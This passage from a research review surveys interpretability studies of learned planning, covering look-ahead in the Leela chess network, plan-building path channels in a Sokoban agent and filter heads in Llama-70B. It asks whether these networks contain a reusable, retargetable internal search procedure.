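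If Leela looks ahead, the square where the third move lands should affect its choice of first move. In layer 10, patching that square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged 0.55.

One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Another 78 heads attend along the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Blocking the heads for the piece making the third move from reading that move's landing square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of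 the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A simple probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

This is strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose its current move. But Jenner and colleagues note that they looked at only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

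Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied Leela on 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network gives a probability of about one half. Patching the square where the third move of one line lands often raised the odds of the other line's first move. One would expect this if the network scores each line partly by where it leads and the lines compete. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

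Cruz's results on individual heads bear more directly on reuse, and they are mixed. The head in layer 12 that carries information back from the third move also does so from the fifth and matters for the seventh, which looks like one mechanism working at several depths. However, its importance depends on the type of position. It matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move and the third move lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter more, and when the first two moves land on different squares, no single head stands out. The layer-12 head is also more important in positions that lead to checkmate, while a neighbouring head is more important in longer lines that do not.

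All these positions come from one game with one final goal, but delivering checkmate and winning a piece, for example, are different immediate aims, and a retargetable procedure could serve both. The network relies on partly different heads for them, which is some evidence against such a procedure, though the heads might feed a common evaluation that nobody has located.

Look-ahead also doesn't always determine Leela's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to test whether look-ahead breaks down there or works normally but is overridden. According to its title, learned priors override look-ahead. An experiment that replaced Leela's goal could therefore fail to change its move even if the search followed the new goal.

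### Planning in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent convolutional network that learns the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of its rules. The version they studied applies its three layers three times before each move. It solves more levels if it gets extra time to compute before its first move.

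In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained simple probes to predict, from the activations at each square, which way a box would leave that square. They then edited the activations to change the probes' predictions. In hard levels, the agent's action changed to match 49% of the time, or 82.5% of the time if a change to any one of the other directions counted. Edits based on a probe for the next target, the representation most like a goal, had the intended effect only 4.6% of the time, or 13.2% by the more generous count.

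They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no representation of how good each plan is. The benefit of extra computing time also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They tested the last requirement on 200 levels where the agent can take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 where it can push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probes' vectors to the activations so that the network represented the short route as unused and the long route as the one to take.

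| Intervention | Layer | Success with trained probes | Success with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent takes the long route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box takes the long route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box takes the long route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random probes varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, but the trained probes did clearly better in the last layer. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent still solved the level, so the goal stayed the same in every trial. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is a set of examples in which the decoded plan first leads into an obstacle and then changes. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in an agent that plays Mini PacMan, but because each game had its own agent, we can't tell from this whether one network would share its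 planner across games.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went beyond probes and examined the weights. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will later move off it in a particular direction. From the weights that connect these channels, they worked out how the network builds a plan:

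1. The input activates a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Other weights extend these segments one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and turn a corner when the straight path is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which spreads back along a segment and erases it if it leads nowhere.
4. Where two segments compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

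The suppression in step 4 amplifies small differences. In a simplified version, each segment's new activation is twice its own minus the other's, with negative values set to zero. Two segments that start at 0.55 and 0.50 become 0.60 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.30, then 1.20 and 0. In a level with two equally good paths, removing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left both paths active, which confirms that this suppression chooses between paths.

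The researchers also erased what channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting them recompute from the current view of the board. Erasing this stored information in all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it in 37 random path channels lowered the share by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels.

This process resembles a search in that the network generates partial plans, discards those that hit a wall, and selects among the rest through the competition. The evaluation is crude because the activations do not encode path length, although the agent loses a little reward for every step. Short paths usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They regard the network as the first clear example of a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned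 to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. Their account seems to me to come closest to satisfying the condition of location, and it goes well beyond the low-confidence conclusion of 2024. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starts.

The network uses the same weights to plan for every box and every target, wherever they are on the board. The architecture imposes most of this apparent reuse across goals, because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position. No one tested retargeting directly. Some channels mark where the targets are, so one could move a target in those channels, leave the rest of the network alone, and see whether the boxes go to the new place. A success would show retargeting only in a weak sense, to new destinations within one kind of task.

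### Filter heads in a language model

The best evidence for retargeting comes from a simpler operation, filtering a list. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B a list of items followed by a request such as "find the fruit". Some attention heads in the middle layers attended from the last token to the items that fit the request. Each head's query at that token seems to encode the criterion ("is this a fruit?"), while the keys encode what each item is.

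To test this, the researchers stored the selected heads' queries from a prompt that asks for a fruit. They then ran a prompt that asks for a vehicle in a different list, which also contained a fruit, and replaced only those heads' queries with the stored ones. If the queries encode the criterion, the model should now choose the fruit in the second list.

The intervention worked in 86.3% of cases with 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the model's total. The same heads worked for people's professions (83.6%), less well for the country of a landmark (57.6%) or a person's nationality (50.4%), and hardly at all for words that rhyme (4.1%). Random heads never worked, and function-vector heads worked in 0.2% of cases. In 65% of cases, adding the queries for two criteria, such as fruit and vehicle, made the model look for items that meet either one.

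Sharma and colleagues also ablated the heads by restricting their attention at the last token to the start-of-text marker. They located heads separately for each of six tasks and tested only questions that the model normally answers correctly.

| Task | Heads ablated | Accuracy without these heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
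| The same, as multiple choice | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Select the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

Heads located on one selection task mostly worked on the others. Counting and checking also require the model to find matching items, but they barely depend on the heads found for them. So the model does not use the same filter for every task where filtering would help.

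The model can filter a list in different ways for the same task, depending on where the question appears. If the question comes before the list, replacing the heads' queries has almost no effect. The model can then check each item as it reads it, mark the matches, and look up the marks later. Sharma and colleagues showed this by planting the mark on a wrong item, which the model then chose. The heads still encode some of the criterion when the question comes first, so the two methods run side by side.

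Filter heads evaluate items against a criterion and select one, but the prompt supplies the candidates, so the model does not generate them or form a plan. The ablations also do not establish how specific the heads' role is, because random heads are a weak control and the experiment does not show whether the model needs filter heads for tasks without lists.

### How the studies score

| Study | Location | Reuse | Retargeting | Specificity |
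|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues and Cruz, chess | Look-ahead, with some sign that two lines compete | One game; heads vary with the type of position | Not tested | Other squares and heads, within chess |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Plans, with examples that resemble search | One game | Route changed, goal kept | Random probes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), Sokoban | Mostly shown | New target squares in one game | Not tested | Equal numbers of other channels, within one game |
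| Sharma and colleagues, lists | Evaluation and selection only | Several selection tasks, but not counting | Shown for most criteria based on meaning | Random heads |

None of these studies meets all four conditions. The Sokoban work located most of a search procedure, but with only one kind of goal. The work on filter heads involves many interchangeable criteria but no search. The two results cannot be combined because they concern different networks and operations.

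Shared internal search is hardest to establish in language models. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the published explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, rest on causal effects measured on individual prompts and are valid only for those prompts. Evidence that a model plans on one prompt therefore doesn't establish that it plans the same way on another prompt, let alone for another goal.

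A direct test would train one agent on several objectives in the same environment, such as pushing boxes onto targets, reaching an exit and blocking an opponent, with a signal indicating the current one. Researchers would locate the planner while the agent pursued one objective, then ablate it during the others and during a task that needs no planning. They would also copy the goal representation from one objective into a run on another. If the agent pursued the copied goal with the same planner, all four conditions would hold for that agent.

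### For and against expecting a shared procedure

The Sokoban agent learned something close to a planner and a model of the game without being given either, which answers the objection that ordinary training would never produce search. The agent is recurrent, and even Vendrov accepts that recursion favours general search in such networks. Driscoll and colleagues' multitask recurrent networks also reused one memory mechanism across several tasks, even when they had spare capacity. Filter heads show that a large language model can keep a criterion separate from the mechanism that applies it, and a retargetable search would need the same separation.

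However, the networks that researchers have examined closely tend to mix shared parts with specialised ones. Leela relies on different heads in different types of position, and Llama-70B has two ways of filtering a list. If a network has more than one way to do something as simple as filtering, a single procedure for all planning would be surprising, at least in a transformer, which cannot run the same weights twice in one pass. The description-length argument for shared search does little to change this, because it is unclear how strongly training favours short descriptions or how many goals a network needs before search is shorter to describe than a collection of rules.

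A language model can also search without an internal search procedure, by writing down a possible answer, checking it and trying another, with the text as its memory. Bush and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, corrects itself this way in its written reasoning. The model applies the same weights again for each new token, so written reasoning can repeat a computation more times than a single pass allows. This may make training less likely to build a search procedure inside the network.
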